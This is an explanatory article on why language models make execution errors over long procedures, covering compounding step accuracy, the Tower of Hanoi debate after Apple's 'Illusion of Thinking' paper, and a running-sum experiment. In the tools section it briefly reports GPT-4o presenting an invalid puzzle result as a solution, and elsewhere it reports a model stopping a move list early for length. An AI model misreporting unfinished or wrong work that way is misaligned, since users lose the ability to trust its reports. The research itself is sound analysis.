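# Execution errors in language models that are given a correct plan

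## Plans, execution and the arithmetic of repeated steps

A large language model can add two numbers almost without fail but still go wrong when it keeps a running total over many additions, even though no addition is harder than the others. Once it writes down a wrong total, the mistake carries over into the later totals. This is an execution error, because the model had the right procedure but carried it out incorrectly.

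*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests the steps of keeping a running total separately to find where errors arise. Models stayed near perfect over many turns when each turn required only looking up a number in a list, or only adding two random integers, with nothing carried over. When they had to add each new integer to the total they had last reported, accuracy fell slowly as the task went on, and it fell further when they also had to look the integer up. The weak point seems to be state tracking, which means keeping and updating an intermediate result. Such errors matter beyond arithmetic because other researchers have taken failures on long, simple tasks as evidence that models cannot reason, and because companies now build agents, which are systems that use a model to take many actions in a row.

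### Planning, execution and knowledge

Sinha and colleagues define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying out those steps. Knowledge is information about the different kinds of step and how to combine their results. In their example, an agent booking a flight could plan to check the times, baggage allowance and airline reviews of every flight, then apply any discounts or reward programmes, then choose on cost and travel time. Each step retrieves a piece of information and combines it with what the agent has gathered so far.

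Such an agent might plan badly and leave out the baggage check, lack the knowledge to apply a discount, or follow the right steps in order but copy down the tenth flight's price when it reaches the eleventh. The customer gets the wrong ticket in each case and cannot tell which fault caused it. If an experimenter gives the model both the knowledge and a plan (a list of steps, a written procedure or an algorithm), the remaining errors are much harder to blame on planning or ignorance.

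A step is the smallest unit of work in a task, such as one lookup and addition, or one move of a disk in a puzzle. A turn is one exchange with the model and may contain one step or many. Step accuracy is the share of cases in which the model does a single step correctly, whether or not its earlier steps were right. Suppose the correct total is 57, the model has written 50, and the next number is −12. If the model writes 38, the step is correct, although the total is wrong. Task accuracy is the share of cases in which every step up to a given point is correct, so this run already counts as a failure. Horizon length is the number of steps at which task accuracy falls below a chosen level, usually 50%.

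### From step accuracy to horizon length

Suppose a model does each step correctly with the same probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. The probability that it does two steps in a row correctly is then p × p, and the probability that it does t steps correctly is p^t.

To find the horizon length H at a success rate s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

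H = ln(s) / ln(p),

rounded up to a whole step. Both logarithms are negative, so the quotient is positive. The table applies the formula to four values of p, with horizons to the nearest step.

| Step accuracy p | Chance of 100 correct steps | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | about 6,930 | about 2,230 |

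When p is close to 1, ln(p) is very nearly −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is about 0.69/(1 − p), where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Since 1 − p is the error rate, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A model whose per-step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% goes from 69 steps to 138.

A small gain in step accuracy, p, lengthens a model's horizon much more when p is already high. Raising p by a tenth of a percentage point adds about 0.02 steps to the horizon at 80% accuracy, nearly 8 steps at 99%, and about 347 steps at 99.8%. The gain in horizon from a fixed small increase in p grows with the inverse square of the error rate.

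The number of steps a model can be given also depends on the success rate required. With p = 0.999, a model has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without error, but for a 99% chance the limit is only about 10 steps. A 50% horizon is convenient for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to how much work one could safely hand over.

### LeCun's argument and its reversal

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Meta and New York University, brought the formula into the debate about language models as an argument against them. He put it on a slide for New York University's debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023) and kept it in his talks for years. A language model writes its output one token, meaning a word or a piece of one, at a time. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2023) pictures all possible outputs as a branching tree, with the correct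 answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the fault was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

LeCun has since qualified the argument. In a 2024 interview, he called the independence of errors a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), and he states that assumption on the slide in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025). *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides of an April lecture at Brown University, does not include the formula, though he still advises anyone interested in human-level AI to stay away from language models.

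Sinha and colleagues use the same equation as LeCun but hold a different term fixed. LeCun fixes the error rate, so the chance of success falls to zero as the task gets longer. They fix the success rate, so the length of task a model can complete grows without limit as its step accuracy approaches 100%. If successive models reach 99%, 99.5% and 99.75% accuracy on single steps, the second gain is half the first, and progress appears to be slowing on a benchmark of short questions. The title of their paper calls this appearance an illusion, because the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success doubles each time, from 69 to 138 to 277.

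The algebra doesn't show how hard it is to halve the error rate each time. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that the scaling laws governing these models severely limit how far they can reduce the uncertainty of their predictions, and that making them reliable enough for scientific inquiry is impractical. If they are right, it may also be impractical to reach the high step accuracies at which small further gains greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. But their claim is about predictions in general, so how step accuracy changes from one model to the next still has to be measured.

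LeCun's n is the number of tokens, while Sinha and colleagues count steps. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects to the token version, arguing that most tokens follow almost automatically from grammar and the preceding text, and that only a minority of key tokens carry a real risk of error. On that view, if a thousand-token answer has twenty key tokens, its risk of error compounds over something closer to twenty tokens than a thousand. The objection is weaker against counting steps, at least when every step is the same small task of looking up a number and adding it.

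### Context, chain of thought and thinking models

Whether one error affects the next depends on how a model produces text. As LeCun explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the input, and repeats with the longer input. This input, called the context, holds the instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and the model's own earlier answers. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the context can hold.

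*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* explains that a model has no hidden state of mind that persists from one token to the next; it is a function from the recent tokens to the probabilities of the next one. A running total therefore survives only if it is written in the context or the model can recompute it from what is written there. If the model writes a wrong total, that total becomes input to later steps like any other text.

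Chain of thought is the practice of having a model write out intermediate work before it answers. Sinha and colleagues prompted it by adding the line "Think step by step before answering" to the instructions, along with worked examples. A model performs a fixed amount of computation per token, which LeCun's 2023 slides list as a weakness, so a model that must answer at once has very few forward passes in which to do all the work. Writing out intermediate results helps by giving the model more passes and by putting those results in the context, where later tokens can draw on them. It also makes the output longer and fills the context window sooner.

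A thinking model writes such reasoning without prompting because its developers trained it to do so with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) quote OpenAI as saying that o1 learned in training to break hard steps into simpler ones, recognise and correct its mistakes, and try a different approach when the current one was not working.

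Sinha and colleagues removed a thinking model's reasoning from the context after each turn and kept only its answers. With ordinary chain of thought, they had to leave the reasoning in, because the models stopped writing any once it was missing from earlier turns. A comparison between the two therefore changes both the training and the contents of the context.

### What the formula assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, says the formula's algebra is fine and the empirical question is whether its assumptions hold. Sinha and colleagues take much the same view and adopt the assumptions only for the derivation, as an aid to intuition.

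The table's most important assumption is that accuracy stays constant, because even a slight rise in the error rate can greatly shorten the horizon. Suppose a model starts with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and the rate rises by 0.01 percentage points with every step. At the hundredth step the model still has an accuracy of about 98.9%, but its 50% horizon is 109 steps, compared with 693 if accuracy had stayed constant.

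Researchers have long had a reason to expect drift, which they call exposure bias. During training, a model predicts the next token of text that people wrote, but in use it continues text that it wrote itself, including its mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) borrows bounds on the resulting errors from imitation learning, the study of machines that learn by copying an expert. If errors do not lead to further errors, their expected total grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the worst case, the error rate climbs steadily and the total grows with the square of the number of steps. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the same mechanism at the level of tokens, where after one error the model conditions every later token on text that contains the error.

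That mechanism also means that steps are not independent, since a past error changes the odds of the next one. But dependence can also lengthen the horizon. If half of all runs are easy, with a step accuracy of 99.9%, and half are hard, with 98.1%, the average is 99%, for which the formula predicts that 13% of runs will complete 200 steps without error. The actual figure would be 42%, because most of the easy runs would finish without error. Average step accuracy is therefore an unreliable basis for predicting long runs, and the prediction can be too high or too low.

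Ruling out repair is too strict for some uses of a model. One commenter on *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* points out that a model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong intermediate answer, revise it and finish correctly, so the chance of a correct ending can rise along the way as well as fall. Another commenter reasonably replied that this does not show a model will cope with text that is less and less like its training data. Some errors are also harmless, as when a flight-booking agent misreads the baggage allowance of a flight it was going to reject anyway. A wrong running total, however, stays wrong until the model recomputes it or a second error cancels the first. Sinha and colleagues drew their numbers from a wide range, −99 to 99, to make such cancellations rare.

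Experiments with supplied plans can test these assumptions because the experimenter knows the correct result of every step. The experimenter can see where a run first goes wrong, whether errors become more frequent afterwards, and whether the model ever recovers. These experiments also bear on whether execution is an ability separate from planning, or whether a model that loses its place in a long procedure has hit a limit that also affects its planning. Another larger question is whether execution mainly determines the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, which the research organisation METR measures in hours of skilled human labour rather than in steps.

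## The Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a set of disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg by moving one top disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. It is a convenient test of execution because one short rule solves it for any number of disks, while the number of moves grows very quickly as disks are added.

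The rule is recursive, meaning that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller copies of it. To move n disks from the first peg to the third, it moves the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, and then the n − 1 disks onto the largest. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, M(n) = 2^n − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, 8 disks take 255 and 10 disks take 1,023.

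### Apple's experiment

In June 2025, a team at Apple made this puzzle the best-known example in an argument about whether language models reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size: the Tower of Hanoi; Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line swap sides; River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat; and Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

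"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and the thinking model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-thinking counterpart DeepSeek-V3. It also included OpenAI's o3-mini in experiments that measured only accuracy. These models were current in early 2025, and the critics' re-runs also date from that year, so the puzzle sizes at which the models failed apply to that generation and can't be assumed to hold for models of 2026.

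Each model attempted each puzzle 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The Tower of Hanoi prompt gave the rules and a worked solution for three disks, and asked for the complete list of moves, each written as a disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. A simulator then played through the list, checking that the pegs existed, that the starting peg was not empty, that the named disk was on top, and that it did not land on a smaller one. A run succeeded only if every move was legal and the whole stack ended on the third peg.

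The solution did not have to be the shortest, so the simulator accepted legal moves in the wrong direction. The model may therefore have departed from the algorithm several moves before the first recorded error.

Without the algorithm in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect at 5 disks, which take 31 moves. The thinking models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its 8-disk puzzles and almost none with 9. The non-thinking models did as well as the thinking models or better on small puzzles, but fell behind on medium ones. Both kinds scored zero on large puzzles. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the thinking models began to write less reasoning, although they had most of their token budget left.

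### The same collapse with the algorithm in the prompt

Shojaee and colleagues then added the solution procedure to the same prompt and told the model it could use the algorithm as a scratchpad. For the Tower of Hanoi, the procedure was pseudocode for the recursive rule above, with an instruction to keep track of the top disk on each peg. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better with the algorithm, and their accuracy collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size as before on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping.

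The team had expected the algorithm to help, because finding a solution should take far more computation than following one. They concluded that the models struggle to verify and carry out logical steps as well as to discover a strategy.

The size at which a model's accuracy collapses is a coarse measure of how much the supplied algorithm helps. Even if the algorithm had halved the error rate per move, the model could have made only about twice as many moves before making an error, which is enough for one more disk. With 25 runs per size, a measured accuracy near 50% also has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The test therefore rules out a large benefit from the algorithm, but not a modest one.

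### Where the first errors fall

Three Pfizer researchers, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), object in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that the Apple team never compared its curves with those that compounding errors alone would produce. They calculate that a model that is 99.99% accurate at each step has only a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk puzzle without an error. They argue that without such a baseline, nobody can tell whether a model is underperforming or performing as probability theory predicts.

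Adding a disk to the puzzle doubles the number of moves in the solution and adds one more. If the model gets each move right with a constant probability p, its chance of a perfect run with the extra disk is therefore p times the square of its chance without it. The table uses p = 99.334%, the value that reproduces DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% success rate at 8 disks. The third column assumes 10 tokens per move.

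| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the move list | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 |

A model with this constant step accuracy would have more than a 40% chance of failing all 25 attempts at 9 disks. Its plotted accuracy would appear to drop sharply there, even though its step accuracy is the same at 9 disks as at any other number. The abruptness of the collapse is therefore not evidence of a special limit on reasoning.

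The position of the first error is more informative. Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but only after more than 100 correct moves with 10. If step accuracy were constant, puzzle size would not affect how soon the first error came, provided the puzzle was long enough for an error to occur.

A single pair of runs would be weak evidence, since a model that averages 100 moves before its first error still has about a 40% chance of making one within the first 50. An average over 25 runs is stronger evidence, because if the true mean were 100 at both sizes, that average would fall below 50 only about once in a thousand times. Khan and colleagues object, with some justification, that the Apple team gave no confidence intervals, so the strength of this evidence depends on how much the gap varied between runs.

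The gap is stranger still because the first 1,023 moves of the 12-disk solution are identical to the entire 10-disk solution. To move 12 disks to the third peg, the recursive procedure must first move 11 disks to the middle peg, which requires first moving 10 disks to the third peg. The early moves with 12 disks therefore cannot be any harder in themselves.

If the gap is real, the model must have approached 12 disks differently from the start. It may have reasoned less before starting the list, consistent with the drop in reasoning that Shojaee and colleagues observed near the collapse, or it may have followed a legal route of its own that soon went wrong. Their data do not show which.

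The thinking models made their first error later on average than the non-thinking versions, but the position of that error varied more. At 8 disks and above, where neither kind of model finished, the non-thinking versions sometimes got further into the solution.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the errors came from sampling, the random choice among likely next tokens. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. It still failed, at 8 disks rather than 9, so sampling is unlikely to be the main cause. The one-disk difference is weak evidence that removing sampling hurt performance, because without sampling the 25 attempts at each puzzle are nearly identical.

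### Two readings of one result

Both sides agree that the models failed to carry out a procedure they were given. The Apple team considers this a failure of reasoning, because a system that understood the procedure could follow it at any length. Sinha and colleagues reply that the problem was execution rather than planning. They argue that a model can begin the correct plan and then make a mistake, so a wrong move late in the list does not prove that the models cannot reason.

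The results with the supplied algorithm give some support to Sinha and colleagues. If a model already knows the recursive rule from its training data, one would expect that including it in the prompt would not change the results. The thinking models also solved puzzles of around 100 moves more than half the time, which they could hardly have done without the rule or an equally good method.

A model that has a plan at 7 disks may not follow it at 12, and the first-error data do not rule out that the model abandons the procedure when the puzzle looks too long. Such an error would be hard to classify as a mistake in executing a single step.

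Execution errors don't explain the River Crossing results well. In the Apple experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule at about the fourth move of an 11-move solution with three pairs of actors and agents, too early for small errors to have accumulated. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because the web has few examples.

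### Output limits and the Lua program

The most widely shared reply to the Apple paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), argues that the reported collapse mainly reflects the design of the experiments. Its first version named "C. Opus, Anthropic", meaning Anthropic's model Claude Opus, as lead author. This led the trade publication RCR Wireless to credit the company in *Anthropic fires back*, which it then corrected. In the second version, Lawsen thanks the model for most of the writing and explains that the preprint server's policies required him to remove its name.

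Lawsen has since said that he meant his rebuttal as a joke. In *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, Kellogg (2025) quotes him calling it "obvious satire" and recalling the moment he realised he had "messed up". The Decoder, a news site, notes that it contained many mistakes, and Marcus, who defends the Apple paper, calls it an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But one of its complaints was correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and the Apple team had scored models as failing it. Shojaee and colleagues restrict the puzzle to fewer than six pairs in the revised version of their paper.

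Critics of the Apple paper argued that the models failed the Tower of Hanoi because they ran out of output tokens. Lawsen's first version assumed that a model had to write out the full list of moves at every stage of its reasoning, so 64,000 tokens would be enough for only 6 or 7 disks. He dropped this assumption after readers pointed out that models don't do this. If the list is written once, at 10 tokens per move, the limit is 12 or 13 disks. Khan and colleagues count 8 tokens per move and also get a limit of about 13 disks. They say this corresponds to the failure points in the Apple paper, but the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks.

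*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that sets puzzles to fit each model's output limit, allows 12 tokens per move, or 3,060 tokens for 8 disks and 12,276 for 10, excluding reasoning. Khan and colleagues estimate that reasoning takes 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for moderately complex puzzles. By these estimates too, the budget remaining after reasoning would hold an 8-disk answer several times over.

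Lawsen's fallback argument is that the models chose to stop listing moves. He cites an attempt to repeat the experiment in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." A grader that accepts only complete lists would count that answer as a collapse.

Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first wrong move came far earlier than any limit, at around move 40 or 50 with 8 disks and within roughly the first 100 moves with 10. That is a good answer for the runs where this happened, because giving up early can't explain an illegal move in the middle of a list. Models may also have cut some answers short, especially on the largest puzzles, and the team removed sizes above 12 disks from the Tower of Hanoi results to address this concern.

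Lawsen also ran a small test in which he asked several models to solve the 15-disk puzzle by writing a Lua function that would print the solution. Listing all 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 all achieved what he calls very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he says he could not afford enough trials for a proper statistical sample.

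The test supports the view that the models know the recursive rule. It cannot show that they can carry it out, because the computer running the program makes all the moves. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple never disputed that the models could write the program, and they think little can be learned from such a test because standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data. If so, the result supports the execution reading, because the same model that can write out the whole procedure correctly makes mistakes when it has to perform it.

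### Asking for a few moves at a time

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles of 3 to 10 disks, with 10 trials at each size. Each request was for only a few moves, which removes the length of the answer as a possible obstacle. The number of moves was fixed, and each request started from the position where the previous one had ended. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks onwards.

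This rules out the output limit as the whole explanation. Compounding errors remain a possible cause, because the model must still make 255 moves, however they are divided among requests, and a single mistake spoils the run. The procedure may also have made the task harder, because a model that starts afresh mid-puzzle has to work out the next sub-goal, while a model that writes one continuous list can look back at its earlier moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues based their prompts on Apple's original ones and did not make the supplied algorithm a condition of the experiment, so some of the failures may well have been in planning.

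Their second arrangement strengthens that suspicion. Two copies of the model took turns, each reading the other's last moves from a shared memory and proposing the next few. The pair began to struggle at only 4 disks, a puzzle that can be solved in 15 moves. In most trials neither copy broke a rule, but they moved disks back and forth in a loop and never finished. Counting only illegal moves would give such a run perfect step accuracy, even though the models had plainly lost track of their progress toward the solution.

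The same researchers re-ran River Crossing with only solvable settings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. One solution repeats a single pattern, in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, for 197 crossings in all. The hardest cases were small ones, with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which have few valid solutions.

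An 8-disk Tower of Hanoi is only about a quarter longer than that 200-move crossing, but the model could not finish it, so the number of steps alone does not determine where a model fails. The Tower of Hanoi requires the model to track much more state. Its next move depends on the position of every disk or on the model's place in a series of nested, unfinished sub-tasks, while the next move in the crossing depends on little more than which bank the boat is on.

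### The argument from tools

Khan and colleagues accept that the supplied-algorithm test isolates a failure of execution, but they attribute it to the test's conditions. They argue that the ban on writing and running code forced the models to transcribe thousands of moves, a task any sensible problem-solver would give to a computer. They call the shortfall an "agentic gap".

Their own experiments used River Crossing, not the Tower of Hanoi. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed every non-trivial puzzle it was given, and it sometimes answered that solvable puzzles were logically impossible. With access to Python, both o4-mini and the non-thinking model GPT-4o solved puzzles of up to five pairs, mostly by using a program to search the possible positions.

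The two models differed on the problem with 20 pairs and a boat for four, which is too large for an exhaustive search. GPT-4o devised a shortcut that did not work, ran it, and presented the invalid result as a solution. o4-mini's first method was also wrong, but it simulated the method, found that it failed, and switched to one that kept each actor and agent together. One such comparison proves little about the two models in general, but it illustrates how tools can take over execution and still leave planning to the model, since Python correctly carried out GPT-4o's flawed plan.

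Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure what models can work through by themselves, and they liken a model using tools to a student using software on an integration exam. Each side is right about its own question, and someone who needs a 15-disk solution should certainly ask for a program. But a tool can only take over a procedure that someone can express as code, and many long tasks, such as comparing the conditions attached to dozens of flights, require the model to read and judge at every step.

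Tools still helped newer models later in 2025. Srivastava and colleagues found that without tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.81% for GPT-5 and by 43.95% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Those figures cover 44 kinds of task, so they include both failures to find a method and failures to carry one out.

### An algorithm is not yet a list of moves

The supplied-algorithm test separates planning from execution only if the algorithm leaves nothing to plan. Critics had suggested that supplying the algorithm made no difference on the Tower of Hanoi because the models had already memorised it, and the Apple team offered Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, as the control. But the pseudocode for Checker Jumping describes a search that tries each possible move in turn and backs up whenever the checkers get stuck, so it still leaves some planning to the model.

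The procedure reaches a dead end even on a board with two red checkers, a gap and two blue checkers. It first slides the inner red checker into the gap, then slides the outer one up behind it. All four checkers are then stuck, after two moves of a puzzle that takes eight, and the model has to undo its work and try another branch. Larger boards have more such dead ends. A model that executes this algorithm is doing the search that a plan should have made unnecessary, so an unchanged collapse on Checker Jumping is weak evidence about whether a real plan would have helped.

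The Tower of Hanoi pseudocode is a much better plan because it determines every move and never leads to a dead end. But it does not list the moves, so the model has to work them out by unrolling the recursion. Each call contributes one move, so 8 disks require 255 calls. Up to eight calls can be open at once, with each outer call waiting for the one inside it to finish, and the pegs swap roles from one level to the next. A model that confuses the spare peg with the target peg at one level will then make a series of legal moves that take disks to the wrong peg.

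Whether an error in unrolling the recursion is one of planning or execution depends partly on how the terms are defined. If planning means deciding which steps to take, the algorithm already determines them, and unrolling it is execution. But unrolling the algorithm is harder than making a specified move, and a model following the pseudocode must do both. When a model fails, the final list of moves does not show whether it misplaced a disk or lost track of where it was in the recursion.

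Other ways of supplying the solution would require less of the model. One well-known rule needs no recursion. On every other move, the solver shifts the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction around the three pegs, and in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. A model following this rule needs to know only the current position and whether the smallest disk was the last to move. The Apple team did not test such a rule, so its results don't show how far the same models would have got with one. A later system that gave a model one move to make at a time completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

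## A running sum with every step supplied

The pseudocode in the Tower of Hanoi experiment determined every move, but the model still had to work out what the moves were. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that removes this work. The model keeps a running total, and each message gives the next number to add.

The prompt holds a dictionary of 100 common five-letter English words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. The total starts at zero. In every turn the model receives one word, the key. It has to look up the key's number, add it to the total, and reply with the new total and nothing else. If S is the total, D the dictionary and k the key, the correct answer at turn t is

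S(t) = S(t − 1) + D[k(t)].

The team chose short words and two-digit numbers to minimize errors caused by how models split text into tokens. For each run, they assigned new random values to the 100 words and drew the keys at random, so the answers could not have appeared in any model's training data. The prompt includes three short worked examples, using a different dictionary, to show the format.

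### Three turns by hand

The prompt printed in the paper gives "adult" the value 84, "fault" −19 and "coach" −31. Suppose a model receives these keys in that order and subtracts 9 instead of 19 at the second turn.

| Turn | Key | Value | True total | Model's total | Step correct? | Run still correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adult | 84 | 84 | 84 | yes | yes |
| 2 | fault | −19 | 65 | 75 | no | no |
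| 3 | coach | −31 | 34 | 44 | yes | no |

The third step is correct because 75 − 31 is 44. The model got two of the three steps right, but the run counts as a success only at turn 1 and as a failure at every later turn. Over many runs, task accuracy can therefore only fall or stay level from turn to turn, while step accuracy could in principle stay constant indefinitely.

Suppose instead that the model had recovered and written 34 at the third turn. The total would be right, but the change from 75 to 34 is not −31, so the step would count as a second error under the paper's definition. Neither measure gives credit for correcting an earlier mistake. This probably matters little when the model has to answer immediately, because correcting the total late in a run would require adding up all the earlier keys again. In a separate test, none of the models could add more than six keys in one answer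 without written reasoning.

### What the model still has to do

The keys supply the plan, so the model doesn't have to decide what to look up, in what order, or when to stop. The dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model needs nothing from its training beyond how to read and add. At each step, the last total and the new key determine what the model should do and the correct answer.

The model can still get the answer wrong by taking the number from the wrong line of the dictionary, misreading its own last total, adding incorrectly, or putting the answer in the wrong form. None of these is a planning error in any ordinary sense, whereas some wrong moves in the Tower of Hanoi were hard to classify.

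### How far the models got

Sinha and colleagues ran the task on two families of open-weight models from 2025, whose parameters anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen3 models had 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma3 models had 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each model attempted the same 100 runs and had to answer without writing any reasoning.

All the models except the two smallest, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, were almost perfect on the first turn. Task accuracy then dropped quickly. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

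A model with a constant step accuracy of 95.5% would have the same horizon, since 0.955^15 is about 0.5. At a constant 99%, which the team plotted for comparison, 86% of runs would still be correct after 15 turns, and the horizon would be 69 turns. With 100 runs, a task accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. This shifts a horizon of this length by about two turns either way, so chance can't explain the gap between 15 and 69.

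The near-perfect first turn is weaker evidence of competence than it looks, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to copy a number from the dictionary. Even 100 correct answers out of 100 would be compatible with a true accuracy of 97%, and a constant 97% would give a horizon of only 23 turns. The first turn and the horizon together therefore don't establish how much accuracy fell in between.

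The team also measured the later turns directly and found that step accuracy, the share of updates that were correct, fell as the runs went on. At least some runs must have become less accurate over time, because step accuracy is averaged over every run at every turn, including runs that have already failed. If each run had its own fixed accuracy, that average would stay flat, even with a mix of easy and hard runs.

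The additions change slightly during a run, which could contribute. Because the values are random and roughly balanced around zero, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of turns, from about 220 after 15 turns to 570 after 100. The model therefore soon has to add two-digit numbers to three-digit totals. This is unlikely to be the main cause in large models. In the team's later experiment with altered histories, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100 if all the earlier totals in the conversation were correct. Smaller models lost some accuracy under those conditions, and larger numbers may be part of the reason.

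Errors are not independent in other state-tracking tasks either. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses reasoning traces in which models made an error on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and on 8.9% of steps that followed an error. The first error may not have caused the second, because the error rate in those traces also rises with depth, so later steps are more likely both to be wrong and to follow a wrong step. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to change the earlier output that the model sees.

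### Larger models last longer

In both families, the larger models kept their totals correct for more turns. Sinha and colleagues write that the gains do not seem to diminish with size, but they decline to call the pattern a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any one family. Their caution is sensible, since three or four points can show a direction, but many different curves would fit them.

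The direction still suggests that the extra parameters make execution more reliable. A common explanation for large models' success is that they store more facts or are better at finding a plan, but neither helps with this task. A modest gain in step accuracy, from 91% to 95.5%, extends the horizon from about 7 turns to 15.

One possible reason is that a larger model contains several redundant circuits for the same job and in effect averages their results. The team took this idea from research on the inner workings of language models, and tried to imitate the averaging by sampling several answers from Gemma3-12B at each turn and keeping the most common one. With one key per turn, this helped only slightly. The result counts against the idea that most errors are random slips, because voting would remove those. It is weaker evidence about redundancy inside a model, because voting can't correct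 an error that most of the samples share, and internal circuits might not share it.

Larger models still did better when the team gave the models ten keys per turn and let them write out their reasoning first, so the advantage of size does not depend on having to answer immediately.

### Format errors and temperature

A model can compute the right total and still be marked wrong for how it formats the answer. Models were instructed to put the total between two answer tags, and the team recorded a format failure if the tags were missing or did not enclose a whole number. They counted these failures as errors but also tracked them separately. The overall rate of format failures was around 0.1, which the team considers low, and they conclude that format was not the main source of failure.

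It is not entirely clear what the 0.1 measures, because the text defines it as a share of samples and the caption to the results calls it a share of errors. If it is a share of errors, formatting hardly matters, but a 10% share of all answers would by itself reduce the horizon to about 7 turns. Near-perfect accuracy on the first turn rules out a rate that high at the start of a run, at least for the larger models, but not later.

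Qwen3-8B was the exception, with a higher rate of format failures. It often wrote the whole addition inside the tags, as in "39 + 51 = 90", which the rules forbade because the experiment was meant to exclude written reasoning. Its measured horizon therefore partly reflects how well it followed the format, so its place in the comparison of model sizes is less certain than the others'. Gemma3-4B also had format failures, because it ran out of context window in later turns, but its accuracy had collapsed well before then.

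The main runs used temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7. The team repeated them at temperature zero and saw the same trends, so random sampling doesn't explain the failures. It didn't explain DeepSeek-R1's failures on the Tower of Hanoi either.

### Lookup, addition and the carried total

Each step in this task requires the model to find a value, add it to the running total, and carry the new total forward. The table compares the full task with the three simpler versions that Sinha and colleagues used to separate these demands.

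| Task | Lookup | Addition | Total carried forward | Accuracy over many turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the value of a key | yes | no | no | near perfect |
| Add two given integers | no | yes | no | near perfect |
| Add a given integer to the running total | no | yes | yes | declines slowly |
| Look up a value and add it to the running total | yes | yes | yes | declines fastest |

The models stayed accurate on the first two tasks as the conversation grew, so length alone did not impair their lookup or addition. Accuracy fell only when they had to carry a running total, which suggests that the difficulty was in tracking state.

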